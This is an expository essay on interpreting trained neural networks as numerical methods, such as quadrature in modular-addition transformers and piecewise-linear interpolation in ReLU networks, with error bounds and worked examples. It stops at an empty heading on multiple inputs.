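# Reading Learned Network Mechanisms Through Numerical Analysis and Approximation Theory

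## Background on neural networks and numerical methods

A neural network is a mathematical function with many constants, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts using examples. Numerical analysis is the branch of mathematics that studies how to compute quantities approximately in finitely many arithmetic steps, and how to prove limits on the error. Researchers who studied the inner workings of small trained networks found that some of them use methods familiar from numerical analysis, though nobody programmed them to. These networks add up the areas of rectangles under a curve, sum a few waves, or join points with straight lines. Numerical analysis has theorems about the error of each method, so a network that uses one might come with an error guarantee that anyone can check from its weights.

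### Networks as weighted sums

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. The bend at zero matters because a network whose activation function is a straight line can compute only straight-line functions, however many neurons it has.

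A network with one hidden layer has a single row of neurons between its input and its output. With one input x and m neurons, it computes

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + … + vₘ·ReLU(wₘx + bₘ) + c

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the input weight and bias of neuron i, vᵢ is its output weight, and c is a constant. Two neurons are enough to produce the absolute value, for example, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. When there are several inputs, each wᵢ becomes a list of weights, and when there are several outputs, each output has its own list of v's. Practitioners call this arrangement an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron): one matrix, then a nonlinear function such as ReLU on each neuron, then a second matrix.

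Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little to reduce the average error on a set of examples. The result is a list of numbers that doesn't explain how the network works, and general theory is of limited help here. Petersen and Zech prove a version of the universal approximation theorem, which shows that one-hidden-layer networks with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem establishes that good weights exist, but not whether training found them or how large a particular trained network's error is.

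Large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form suited to analyzing its parts. The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in small experiments, whole numbers. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts a running total, the residual stream, to which every later layer adds its output. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP layers then process each position separately. An unembedding matrix converts the final total into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

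The smallest transformers compute something close to the one-line formula above. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trains one-layer transformers with attention held constant at one half for every token. This leaves a linear embedding, a ReLU and another linear map. Each logit is then a weighted sum over 512 ReLU neurons, plus a small contribution that bypasses the MLP layer.

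### Toy models and modular addition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge success by whether knowing the mechanism lets people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposals. The checking has often gone badly. They cite interpretations that seemed convincing but later proved false, and write that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

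Proposed mechanisms are easier to check in toy models. If a small network performs a task with known right answers for all inputs, a researcher can run the network on every input, retrain it from many random starting points, and compare a proposed mechanism's numerical predictions with the network's outputs. Researchers can also write the weights by hand, then test whether an interpretability method recovers the known mechanism. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, cautions that toy findings may not apply to large networks, and describes current research as confined to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. Sharkey and colleagues also worry about incentives, since a field that studies only toy models may produce methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. Most of the evidence on learned numerical methods comes from toy models, so both cautions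 apply to it.

The recurring toy task in this work is modular addition, which is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12, because dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Clock and the Pizza* that one can do this addition by representing each number as an angle, adding the angles, and seeing where the clock hand ends up.

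In experiments, the modulus p is usually prime, and the inputs a and b run from 0 to p − 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and trained their main network on 30% of them. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used p = 23. They call the task a canonical problem because it is simple to define yet shows rich learning behaviour. The network receives each number as a symbol, with no indication that 8 comes between 7 and 9, and outputs p logits. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A computer can run through all 12,769 pairs in moments, so researchers can compare any claim about the network's error with the true error.

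### The parts of a numerical scheme

A numerical scheme is a fixed procedure that approximates a mathematical quantity in finitely many arithmetic steps. The area under a curve is a standard example. Calculus defines this area as a limit that no computer can carry out literally, and most curves have no convenient formula for it, so in practice one evaluates the curve at some points and combines the values.

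The University of Bath's *Chapter 3 Numerical integration*, a set of lecture notes, treats such recipes in a general form called quadrature:

w₀·f(x₀) + w₁·f(x₁) + … + w_N·f(x_N)

The target quantity is the integral of f, the exact area. The points xᵢ are the nodes, and the factors wᵢ are the node weights, which are different from a network's weights. The error is the exact integral minus the sum. One example in the notes is the area under √x between 1/4 and 1, which is exactly 7/12, or about 0.5833. The trapezium rule puts a node at each end, each with weight 3/8, and gives 0.5625. Simpson's rule adds a node in the middle and uses node weights 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. It gives 0.5828, with an error about 38 times smaller than the trapezium rule's.

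A quadrature rule and a one-hidden-layer network are both weighted sums of function values. This similarity is generally only formal, but Yip and colleagues argue that their modular addition networks actually perform quadrature, with the neurons serving as nodes.

Cutting the interval into short steps of width h and applying a simple rule on each can make a scheme more accurate. The choice of rule determines how fast the error falls as h shrinks. The table below shows this for the area under x² between 0 and 1, which is exactly 1/3. The rectangle rule here uses the height of the curve at the left end of each step, and the trapezium rule joins the points on the curve at both ends with a straight line.

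| Step size h | Size of error, rectangle rule | Size of error, trapezium rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1146 | 0.0104 |
| 1/8 | 0.0599 | 0.0026 |
| 1/16 | 0.0306 | 0.00065 |
| 1/32 | 0.0155 | 0.00016 |

Halving the step size h roughly halves the error of the rectangle rule and quarters that of the trapezium rule. The order of convergence is the power of h at which the error shrinks, so the rectangle rule has order 1 and the trapezium rule order 2. Simpson's rule has order 4 on sufficiently smooth functions, so halving h divides its error by about 16. For a trained network, which has a fixed number of neurons, knowing the order of its scheme would indicate how the error should change in a wider network of the same kind, but not how large the error is in the trained network itself.

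### Kinds of error and kinds of bound

All the errors in the table are truncation errors, which come from stopping after finitely many steps and would remain even if the computer's arithmetic were exact. Rounding error occurs because computers keep only a limited number of digits, about seven in the 32-bit format common for small networks. When only a few hundred neurons approximate an integral, truncation error should be much larger than rounding error, but a rigorous guarantee has to cover both.

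In practice the exact error is usually out of reach, since anyone who knew it could subtract it and have the exact answer. Analysts prove bounds instead. For the trapezium rule on an interval from a to b, the University of Bath notes derive the bound

error ≤ (b − a)/12 × (largest size of f″) × h²

where f″ is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply the curve bends. For x² the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the bound is h²/6, and this matches the last column of the table exactly. It is an a priori bound, one that follows from general facts about f before anyone runs the scheme. An a posteriori bound uses the finished approximation itself. For a trained network that is the more natural kind, because no designer spaced the nodes evenly. Training put them wherever it put them, and their positions have to come from the weights.

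The trapezium bound also requires a second derivative everywhere, which ReLU lacks at its corner. A cruder bound uses the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch a difference between two inputs. If the constant is L, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for every x and y. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, and x² has 2 on the interval from 0 to 1. At a distance d from a node, the function differs from its value at the node by at most L·d. Adding up these possible gaps over all the rectangles gives an error of at most L(b − a)h/2. For x² this comes to h, or 0.25 at a step of 1/4, where the true error is 0.1146. The bound is more than twice the true error because it has to hold for every function with the same Lipschitz constant. Yip and colleagues rely on a bound of this type, with a Lipschitz constant of 2.

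Some guarantees concern the worst case, meaning the largest error on any input, and others concern the average error over inputs. Machine learning mostly uses averages. Petersen and Zech use "risk" to mean a network's expected error on new data from the same source as the training data. A network with a low average error can still make large errors on individual inputs. For example, image classifiers that do well overall can fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference.

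Testing on samples measures a network's average error well but can miss its worst error. Suppose a network gets exactly one of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 wrong. A test on 1,000 different sums, picked at random, will miss the mistake about 92% of the time. Continuous inputs make the problem worse, since the function could jump anywhere between two tested points. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the function can change, so combining it with samples gives a worst-case bound. But the number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of input variables. Ten test values for each of ten variables make ten billion combinations. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires either checking every input or knowing something about the function's structure, which a correct account of the network's mechanism would provide.

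A bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to add to what one would know without it. For example, a proof that a network errs on at most 140% of its inputs is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Petersen and Zech describe a well-known case in which classical bounds on how well a network will do on new data become vacuous. These bounds compare the network's complexity, roughly its number of parameters, with the number of training examples, and modern networks typically have more parameters than examples.

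The usual measure of a numerical scheme's accuracy is relative error, which is the error divided by the size of the true quantity. A scheme that always answered zero would have a relative error of exactly 1, so Yip and colleagues count a bound as non-vacuous only if it is below 1. A non-vacuous bound, such as 0.9, may still be far too loose to show that the correct answer has the highest logit, because that depends on how the error compares with the margin. Running a network on every possible input gives a perfect worst-case bound and requires no understanding of the network, but the number of inputs soon makes this impossible outside toy tasks. Researchers therefore look for compact proofs, which establish a model's performance with much less computation than the exhaustive check.

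## The argument for reading a network as a numerical method

The claim that a network performs quadrature, or any other numerical method, needs a definition strict enough that the claim can turn out to be false. A trained network implements a numerical scheme if an analyst can supply:

- **A map** from the weights to the parts of the scheme. For quadrature, the map gives each neuron a node and a node weight.
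- **A target**, which is the exact mathematical quantity that the scheme approximates. The analyst must be able to state it without referring to the trained weights.
- **A measured residual**, which is the difference between the network's output and the output of the scheme with those parts. A guarantee requires it to be small on every input.

The residual is separate from the truncation error, which is the gap between the scheme's output and the target. If a network followed the trapezium rule almost perfectly but used only three nodes, the residual would be tiny and the truncation error large. The network's distance from the target is at most the sum of the two.

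The modular addition networks of Yip and colleagues illustrate the definition. Each neuron responds to a wave, and the wave's phase (its shift along the axis, written as an angle) is the node. The strength of the neuron's connections gives the node's weight, which can be pictured as the width of a rectangle. The target is an integral over all phases, and its exact value is highest for the correct answer. They measured the truncation error over all inputs and found it to be 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The residual comes partly from small waves of other frequencies, although for most neurons a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the neuron's input.

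### Designed and possible schemes

Some networks use a numerical method because engineers built it in. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) reviews algorithmic unrolling, in which researchers design an architecture to imitate a particular algorithm, typically with one layer for each iteration. Researchers have unrolled algorithms for recovering signals from few measurements and for solving differential equations. In neural ordinary differential equations, a network supplies the rate of change of some quantity, and a standard solver steps that quantity forward in time. Fourier neural operators have a Fourier transform inside their layers. In all these cases the designer knows the method before training starts. When a network with a generic architecture learns a method, an analyst has to discover it in the weights.

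Other results show only that a network could carry out a scheme. The main theorem of Kratsios and colleagues starts from a finite recipe of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and maxima, that computes a function to within an error ε. It shows that some network computes the same function to within 2ε, and it bounds the network's depth, width and number of nonzero weights. The proof replaces each operation with a small block of neurons and connects the blocks as in the recipe. Quadrature, Newton–Raphson root finding and solvers for some differential equations all have such recipes. The theorem covers activation functions that are not piecewise linear, but ReLU networks have similar constructions.

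The block that squares a number shows how far this can be from anything training would produce. In its simplest form, it takes a smooth activation function σ, a point b where σ curves, and a small step h, and computes

x² ≈ [σ(b + 2hx) − 2σ(b + hx) + σ(b)] / (h²·σ″(b))

The approximation improves as h shrinks, but the network then has to divide by h². With h = 0.001, this multiplies rounding errors by about a million, so an error in the seventh decimal place becomes an error of about 0.1. Kratsios and colleagues note that their bounds cover the number of neurons and weights, but not numerical precision or training time.

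Existence results now cover even very small systems. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that one neuron, applied repeatedly to its own earlier outputs, can approximate every intermediate value of any circuit of a given size, in a number of steps that grows as the square of that size. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power is a baseline that architectures share. If nearly any architecture can emulate nearly any standard scheme, this ability is hardly evidence that a particular trained network uses one.

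### The integral over possible neurons

Approximation theory offers a sense in which every network with one hidden layer is a quadrature rule. Imagine a layer that contains every possible neuron, one for each choice of input weights a and threshold b. Its output is an integral,

f(x) = ∫ γ(a, b)·σ(a·x − b) da db

where σ is the activation function and γ(a, b) is the output weight per unit of parameter space. As *A unified Fourier slice method to derive ridgelet transform* (2024) explains, a finite network is the same integral with γ concentrated at isolated points. A network of width n is therefore a quadrature rule with n nodes, where each node is one neuron's pair (a, b). The same nodes serve for every input x. The idea is old: *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator* (2015) traces a line of work that includes the ridgelet transform, a formula from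 the late 1990s for finding a suitable γ for a given function.

This view leads to a famous result on how many neurons a network needs. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions of d variables on a ball of radius r. The bound depends on a constant C, which measures how strongly the function oscillates: break the function into waves, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. For cos(kx), C is simply k. Barron proved that for every n there is a network with n neurons such that

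average squared error ≤ (2rC)²/n

The typical error is thus of order 1/√n. If r and C are both 1, 100 neurons suffice for a typical error of 0.2, and 400 suffice for 0.1. Barron's neurons are sigmoidal, meaning their output levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) has this shape, so ReLU networks satisfy the same bound with twice as many neurons.

The proof expresses the function as an integral over neurons, then picks n neurons at random from the right distribution. This is Monte Carlo integration, whose error falls as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. By contrast, Barron showed that if one fixes n functions in advance and adjusts only their coefficients, the squared error for the worst function in the class cannot fall faster than about (1/n)^(2/d). With 20 variables and n = 1,000, and ignoring constants, this bound is about 0.5, against 0.001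 for networks with adjustable neurons. However, C can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Later work improved the rate, but *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) notes that one improvement is significant only in low dimensions.

Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, made the link to quadrature exact in a different setting. Random features are neurons, or other simple functions, whose input weights are chosen at random and then fixed, so that fitting adjusts only the output weights. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs and defines a class of functions. In kernel quadrature, one chooses nodes and node weights that keep the integration error small for every function in that class up to a given size. Bach proved that this is a special case of approximation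 with random features, since the two errors are equal for a particular choice of features. He also showed how many nodes are necessary. For example, for periodic functions with s well-behaved derivatives on an interval, the best possible error with n nodes shrinks as 1/nˢ, and nodes drawn from a suitable distribution come close to this rate.

Neither result describes a particular trained network. Barron proved that good neurons exist, but noted that no known algorithm was guaranteed to find them in a reasonable time. Bach draws nodes from a chosen probability distribution, whereas training moves them. Bach's lower bounds hold for any nodes, including trained ones, but they concern the hardest function in a class, and a trained network may be approximating a much easier one. *The global optimum of shallow neural network is attained by ridgelet transform* (2018) comes closer to training by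 finding the best solution for an idealized network that contains all possible neurons. A real network has finitely many neurons, and training may not reach its best solution. Bounding its error requires reading the nodes from its weights.

### Relabelling, lookup tables and rival schemes

The definition of quadrature requires a target that does not depend on the trained weights. Without this requirement, "quadrature" might just be a new name for any hidden layer that is a weighted sum. One can always draw a bar chart in which each bar's area equals one term of the sum. The total area then matches the network's output exactly, but the chart gives no new information because its heights and widths came from the network.

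Yip and colleagues set out conditions for treating a layer's sum as an integral. It must be possible to arrange the neurons along a line or curve. Each neuron's weight must be roughly proportional to the distance between its neighbours on either side, as the width of a rectangle would be. Neighbouring neurons must also respond almost alike to every input, so that their values trace a nearly continuous curve. Many layers would probably fail these conditions. In a network trained on photographs, for instance, the neurons' input weights may vary in hundreds of independent directions, with no natural order along a line.

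A lookup table is harder to classify. A network could in principle store the answer to each of the 3,481 sums modulo 59. Such a table approximates nothing, although one could call it a scheme with a node at every input and no error. Checking it means checking every entry. Yip and colleagues call a description that evaluates a layer on every possible input a "null interpretation". A table with fewer entries and a rule for filling the gaps does count as a scheme. If the rule joins neighbouring entries with straight lines, for example, the error depends on how much the function bends between them.

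Two schemes may also agree on all the data, sometimes because they differ only in name. For example, the rectangle and trapezium rules with equal steps give identical sums over a full cycle of a periodic function, because the function has the same value at both ends. In other cases the proposed mechanisms really differ. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Chughtai et al. and Stander et al., who analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that each seemed valid but contradicted each other. Researchers have also proposed rival explanations of modular addition networks.

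Outputs alone cannot always settle such disputes. *Ghosts in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a nonzero distribution of output weights γ can produce a function that is zero everywhere, and that finite networks show nearly the same cancellation. A small example is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1 = 0

which holds for every x. Adding these four neurons and the constant to a network changes its weights but none of its outputs.

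A guarantee on a network's error may not depend on which numerical scheme is the "real" one. If an analyst proves from the weights that the error is below some limit on every input, the limit holds even if another scheme describes the network equally well. The choice of scheme does matter for predicting what happens when someone widens, retrains or edits the network.

### Tests that separate schemes

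Structure in the weights is one test of whether a network uses a proposed scheme, as long as the structure is specific to that scheme. In 2023 Andrey Gromov proposed an explicit formula for a related modular addition network and showed that each neuron's weights follow mostly one frequency. Yip and colleagues argue that this was not enough evidence that the network uses the formula, because a different algorithm might share the property. Their own integral requires a more unusual property. The phase of each neuron's output weights must be twice the phase of its input weights, and they found that it was.

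Another test is to train networks of different widths and see how fast the error falls. The usual rates for integrals in one variable, which Bach lists, differ enough to tell many schemes apart:

| Scheme | Error with n nodes, up to a constant | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (random nodes) | 1/√n | Divides the error by about 1.4 |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo (evenly spread nodes with equal weights) | 1/n | Divides it by 2 |
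| Trapezium rule | 1/n² | Divides it by 4 |
| Simpson's rule | 1/n⁴ | Divides it by 16 |

The last two rates assume that the function is smooth enough. The test also assumes that wider networks use their extra neurons as extra nodes for the same integral. A modular addition network might use them for other frequencies instead, so the comparison should count the nodes for each frequency.

Deliberately changing the weights can test a scheme more directly. Deleting a neuron is not very informative, since it removes one term from the sum whatever the sum represents. A better test in the modular addition network would shift every neuron's input phase by the same angle and every output phase by twice that angle. The integral covers a full cycle, so its value would not change, and the quadrature reading therefore predicts that the outputs would hardly change. It also predicts that spacing the nodes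 evenly and giving them equal node weights would reduce the truncation error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to make predictions that could fail, as these could. They also favour explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that small modifications make them less accurate or more complicated.

### Four premises for a guarantee

A scheme that passes these tests helps to explain the network. Turning the explanation into a guarantee takes a further argument:

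1. The weights fit a numerical scheme up to a small residual.
2. The scheme has an error theorem, and these weights meet its conditions.
3. Computing the constants in the theorem is cheaper than running the network on every input.
4. The combined errors are smaller than the margin.

Therefore, the network's behaviour is guaranteed on all the inputs that the theorem covers.

The margin in premise 4 is the margin the exact target would produce. Suppose that on some input the target gives the correct answer a logit of 1.0 and the best wrong answer 0.6, a margin of 0.4. If each of the network's logits is within 0.15 of its target, the correct answer gets at least 0.85 and every wrong answer at most 0.75, so the network must be right. If the logits can be off by 0.25, the correct answer could fall to 0.75 while a wrong one rises to 0.85. To guarantee a correct answer, the error in each logit must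 therefore stay below half the margin, unless one can bound the error in the gap between the logits directly.

The main objection to premise 1 is that a scheme can closely fit most of a network and still leave out small components that change the network's answers. Premise 2 is vulnerable because the strongest error theorems assume smooth functions or well-placed nodes, while trained networks often have ReLU corners and unevenly spaced neurons. One objection to premise 3 is that the calculation takes little compute only once someone has found the scheme, and Yip and colleagues describe finding it as highly labour-intensive. Premise 4 may be the hardest to satisfy because worst-case errors add up. Even for a single layer, Yip and colleagues' main bounds are more than ten times the errors they measured, and they have yet to bound the error in the logits without neglecting some terms.

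## Piecewise-linear interpolation in ReLU networks

Piecewise-linear interpolation is the easiest numerical scheme to compare with a network. It joins known points of a function with straight segments, which meet at knots. Every ReLU network with one input also computes a chain of straight segments, which an analyst can work out exactly from the weights. The error theorem for this scheme also has a short proof. The four-premise argument can therefore succeed for a network with one input and an explicit target function. It is much harder to extend to many inputs or to behaviours without such a target.

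### Reading knots from the weights

A neuron ReLU(wx + b) outputs zero on one side of x = −b/w and follows a sloping line on the other, so it bends at that point. Multiplying the neuron by its output weight v and adding other neurons doesn't move the bend. A network with m neurons in one hidden layer therefore has at most m bends, or knots, one for each neuron whose input weight isn't zero.

The slope changes by v·|w| from left to right across a knot. If w is positive, the neuron switches on at the knot and adds v·w to the slope. If w is negative, the neuron switches off and its v·w is subtracted, which is the same as adding v·|w|. Far to the left, only neurons with negative w are active, so the starting slope is the sum of their v·w.

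Consider a network with three neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + (2/9)·ReLU(3x − 1) + (2/9)·ReLU(−3x + 2) − 4/9

| Neuron | w | b | v | Knot −b/w | Slope change v·\|w\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Only the third neuron has a negative w, so the starting slope is (2/9)·(−3) = −2/3. Adding the slope changes in order gives slopes of 1/3 between 0 and 1/3, 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, and 5/3 after that. At 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the network outputs 0, 1/9, 4/9 and 1, which are the squares of the inputs. Between 0 and 1, the network is therefore the piecewise-linear interpolant of x² with three pieces of equal width, so the residual is zero on that interval.

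Three neurons could not generally do more. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that W neurons can match any W + 1 points but usually not W + 2. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) shows that infinitely many weight settings produce the same chain of segments. For example, doubling a neuron's w and b and halving its v leaves the knots and slope changes the same, so they describe the function better than the raw weights do. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) shows how to get weights from the function by putting a neuron with input weight 1 at each chosen point and setting its output weight to the slope change there.

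### The error bound

Suppose the second derivative of the target g is at most M in absolute value. On a piece of length h between a and b, let e(x) be g(x) minus the straight segment's value at x. The segment meets g at both ends, so e is zero there. A straight line's second derivative is zero, so e has the same second derivative as g.

Now compare e with the arch p(x) = (M/2)(x − a)(b − x), which is also zero at both ends and has second derivative −M everywhere. The second derivative of p − e is −M − g″(x), which is never positive, so the graph of p − e never bends upwards. A curve that starts and ends at zero and never bends upwards cannot dip below zero in between. Hence e is at most p, and the same argument applied to −e shows that −e is at most p as well. The arch is highest in the middle, where it equals (M/2)(h/2)². This gives

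error ≤ h²/8 × (largest size of g″)

For x² with eight equal pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, h is 1/8, M is 2 and the bound is 2/(8 × 64) = 1/256, or about 0.004. The largest error equals this bound. At x = 1/16, for example, x² is 1/256 and the segment's height is 1/128, a difference of 1/256. The largest error of the three-piece network above is 1/36. The trapezium rule computes the area under these segments, so its error also falls in proportion to h².

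A trained network rarely matches the target exactly at its knots. If it misses by at most δ at both ends of a piece, it stays within δ of the true interpolant along the whole piece, because the gap between two straight lines is largest at an end. The total error on the piece is then at most δ + Mh²/8. A checker can compute this bound for every piece by finding the knots and evaluating the network and the target at each knot and at the two ends of the interval. The largest of these bounds holds for every real number in the interval, and the work grows roughly with the number of neurons.

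*Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (Welper, 2026) discusses the function ½√x, which fails the condition on the second derivative because its second derivative is infinite at zero. Interpolating it with eight equal pieces gives a largest error of about 0.044, 11 times the error for x², and halving that error takes four times as many pieces. Welper notes that for smooth targets, even spacing has the same rate as the best placement. For ½√x, crowding the knots near zero restores the usual rate, at which doubling the number of knots quarters the error, so unevenly spaced knots in a trained network are not in themselves a defect.

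### How depth folds the line

With one hidden layer, 1,024 pieces on the interval from 0 to 1 take 1,024 neurons. Deeper networks can reuse their pieces. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts from a "tooth" function g that rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half. Three neurons can produce it:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

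The tooth folds the interval in two, so 1/4 and 3/4 both map to 1/2. Anything the next layer computes on the folded interval therefore appears twice on the original one. Applying g twice gives two teeth, applying it three times gives four, and each further layer doubles the number.

The approximation of x² starts with the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is too high by 1/4 at its midpoint. Subtracting g(x)/4 corrects this and leaves two segments, each too high by 1/16 at its own midpoint. Subtracting g(g(x))/16 corrects both, and the next correction is g(g(g(x)))/64. At each step, all the segments need the same correction because x² has a constant second derivative. After m steps, the network equals the piecewise-linear interpolant of x² with 2ᵐ equal pieces, and its maximum error is 2^(−2m−2).

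| Folds m | Pieces | Error | Neurons, one hidden layer | Neurons, with folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/4,096 | 32 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/4,194,304 | 1,024 | 30 |

The last column assumes, as Yarotsky does, that every layer can feed the output directly. A network that can square can also multiply, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and it can build polynomials from products.

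The savings are smaller for less regular functions. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) establishes how accurately networks of width N and depth L can approximate the hardest function of a given smoothness. For D inputs and a bounded second derivative, the best possible error is (N²L² log N)^(−2/D), up to a constant factor. With one input, doubling either the width or the depth divides this error by about 16. But doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it, so adding depth achieves the same gain in accuracy with fewer weights.

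Networks that reach such rates divide the input range into cells and store information about the function in the digits of individual weights, which later layers extract. This structure is very different from a simple chain of segments. In *On the growth of the parameters* (2026), Holler and Morina study an earlier construction of this kind, which needs very steep slopes near the cell edges. For functions of one input with a bounded second derivative, their bound on its largest weight grows as N⁹. Nagler's version keeps the weights bounded, but it also relies on a precise coding scheme that there is no obvious reason to expect training to produce.

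Depth also makes knots harder to read. A neuron in the second layer receives a function that already has bends, so its input can cross zero many times, and it adds a knot at each crossing. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) works through the smallest case, in which one neuron feeds another. The position of the second knot depends on the weights of both layers, and the knot exists only if the first neuron is active there.

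### What training finds

The rates above assume the best available weights. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, call the error that remains with these weights approximation error. A trained network also has statistical error, from learning on a finite sample, and optimisation error, from imperfect training. Of the analyses they review in full, the few that cover all three types of error rely on a special architecture and training method.

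Ordinary training seldom produces the folded solutions. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, prove that very wide one-input networks with random starting weights have, on average, about as many knots as neurons, whatever their depth. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, report that Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that this count also changes little during training. Milkert and colleagues then rewrote the weights of small networks so that the number of pieces had to double with each layer. On convex one-input functions, these networks reached errors several orders of magnitude below those of normally trained networks of the same size, which shows that better solutions exist that gradient descent from random weights doesn't find.

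For networks with one hidden layer, theorists have worked out where the knots should go. One line of work considers the network with the smallest weights that fits the training data exactly. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) proves that between neighbouring data points, such a fit bends only upwards or only downwards. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that in some gaps the fit has a kink instead of running straight from one data point to the next. For networks with several outputs, *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) finds that extra knots raise the weight penalty unless the outputs' slope changes are aligned. Because knots can fall between data points, a checker should take h from the distance between knots rather than the distance between data points.

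*Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) studies training in a mean-field limit, which treats the neurons of a very wide layer as a continuous distribution. With a penalty on large weights and a little random noise in each training step, the network converges to a piecewise-linear function as the noise shrinks, with at most three knots between neighbouring data points. The number of distinct knots can thus depend on the amount of data, even in a network with thousands of neurons. In one simulation with 1,000 neurons, the network learned two knots when one would have been enough to fit the data.

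When training is "lazy", meaning that the weights hardly move from their starting values, the network learns a different kind of interpolant. Shevchenko and colleagues cite proofs that it is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The network is still piecewise linear at a fine enough scale, but its many tiny bends together approximate the curve. To predict how its error depends on the amount of data, an analyst would therefore need the theorem for cubic splines.

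Little published work examines the knots of trained networks directly. The closest example is *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), which plots the learned knots of one-input networks at different learning rates. None lay exactly on a data point, and at large learning rates most lay outside the range of the data, where they cannot bend the function between data points. Work from 2025 and 2026 is mainly theoretical. Kogan and colleagues count knots before training, and Welper proves that good solutions spread a measure of local difficulty evenly over the neurons. For one-input networks, this means more knots where the target is hard to approximate.

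The forum post *On polytopes* is sceptical that individual knots mean anything. It argues that even for a function as simple as sin(x), the knots' exact positions are mostly noise, and only their density carries information, about how sharply the function curves. If that is right, knots are a poor guide to what a network has "understood", and we should not expect them to match between training runs. The error bound still holds, because it depends only on the positions and heights of the knots, not on why they are there.

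Trained networks also use their knots less well than the classical method does. In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) compared ReLU networks with simplex interpolation, which extends linear interpolation to several inputs by dividing the input space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with data points at the corners, and fitting a linear function on each. With the same data and number of parameters, simplex interpolation was more accurate for one or two inputs. With one input, the networks could have represented the interpolant exactly, so they were less accurate entirely because of optimisation error.

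Recent results on precision, though not specific to ReLU, also show a gap between what networks can represent and what training finds. Liu and Baig (2025), in *BWLer (Part 2)*, found that trained networks stall at an error of about 10⁻⁸ on simple interpolation tasks, although 64-bit arithmetic allows about 10⁻¹⁶. Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Constructing Machine-Precision Neural Networks with Quasi-Interpolants*, reach that limit by calculating the weights explicitly. An error of 10⁻⁸ is small enough for most purposes, but no theorem about the architecture would have predicted it, so δ, the error at the knots, has to be measured.

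### Many inputs

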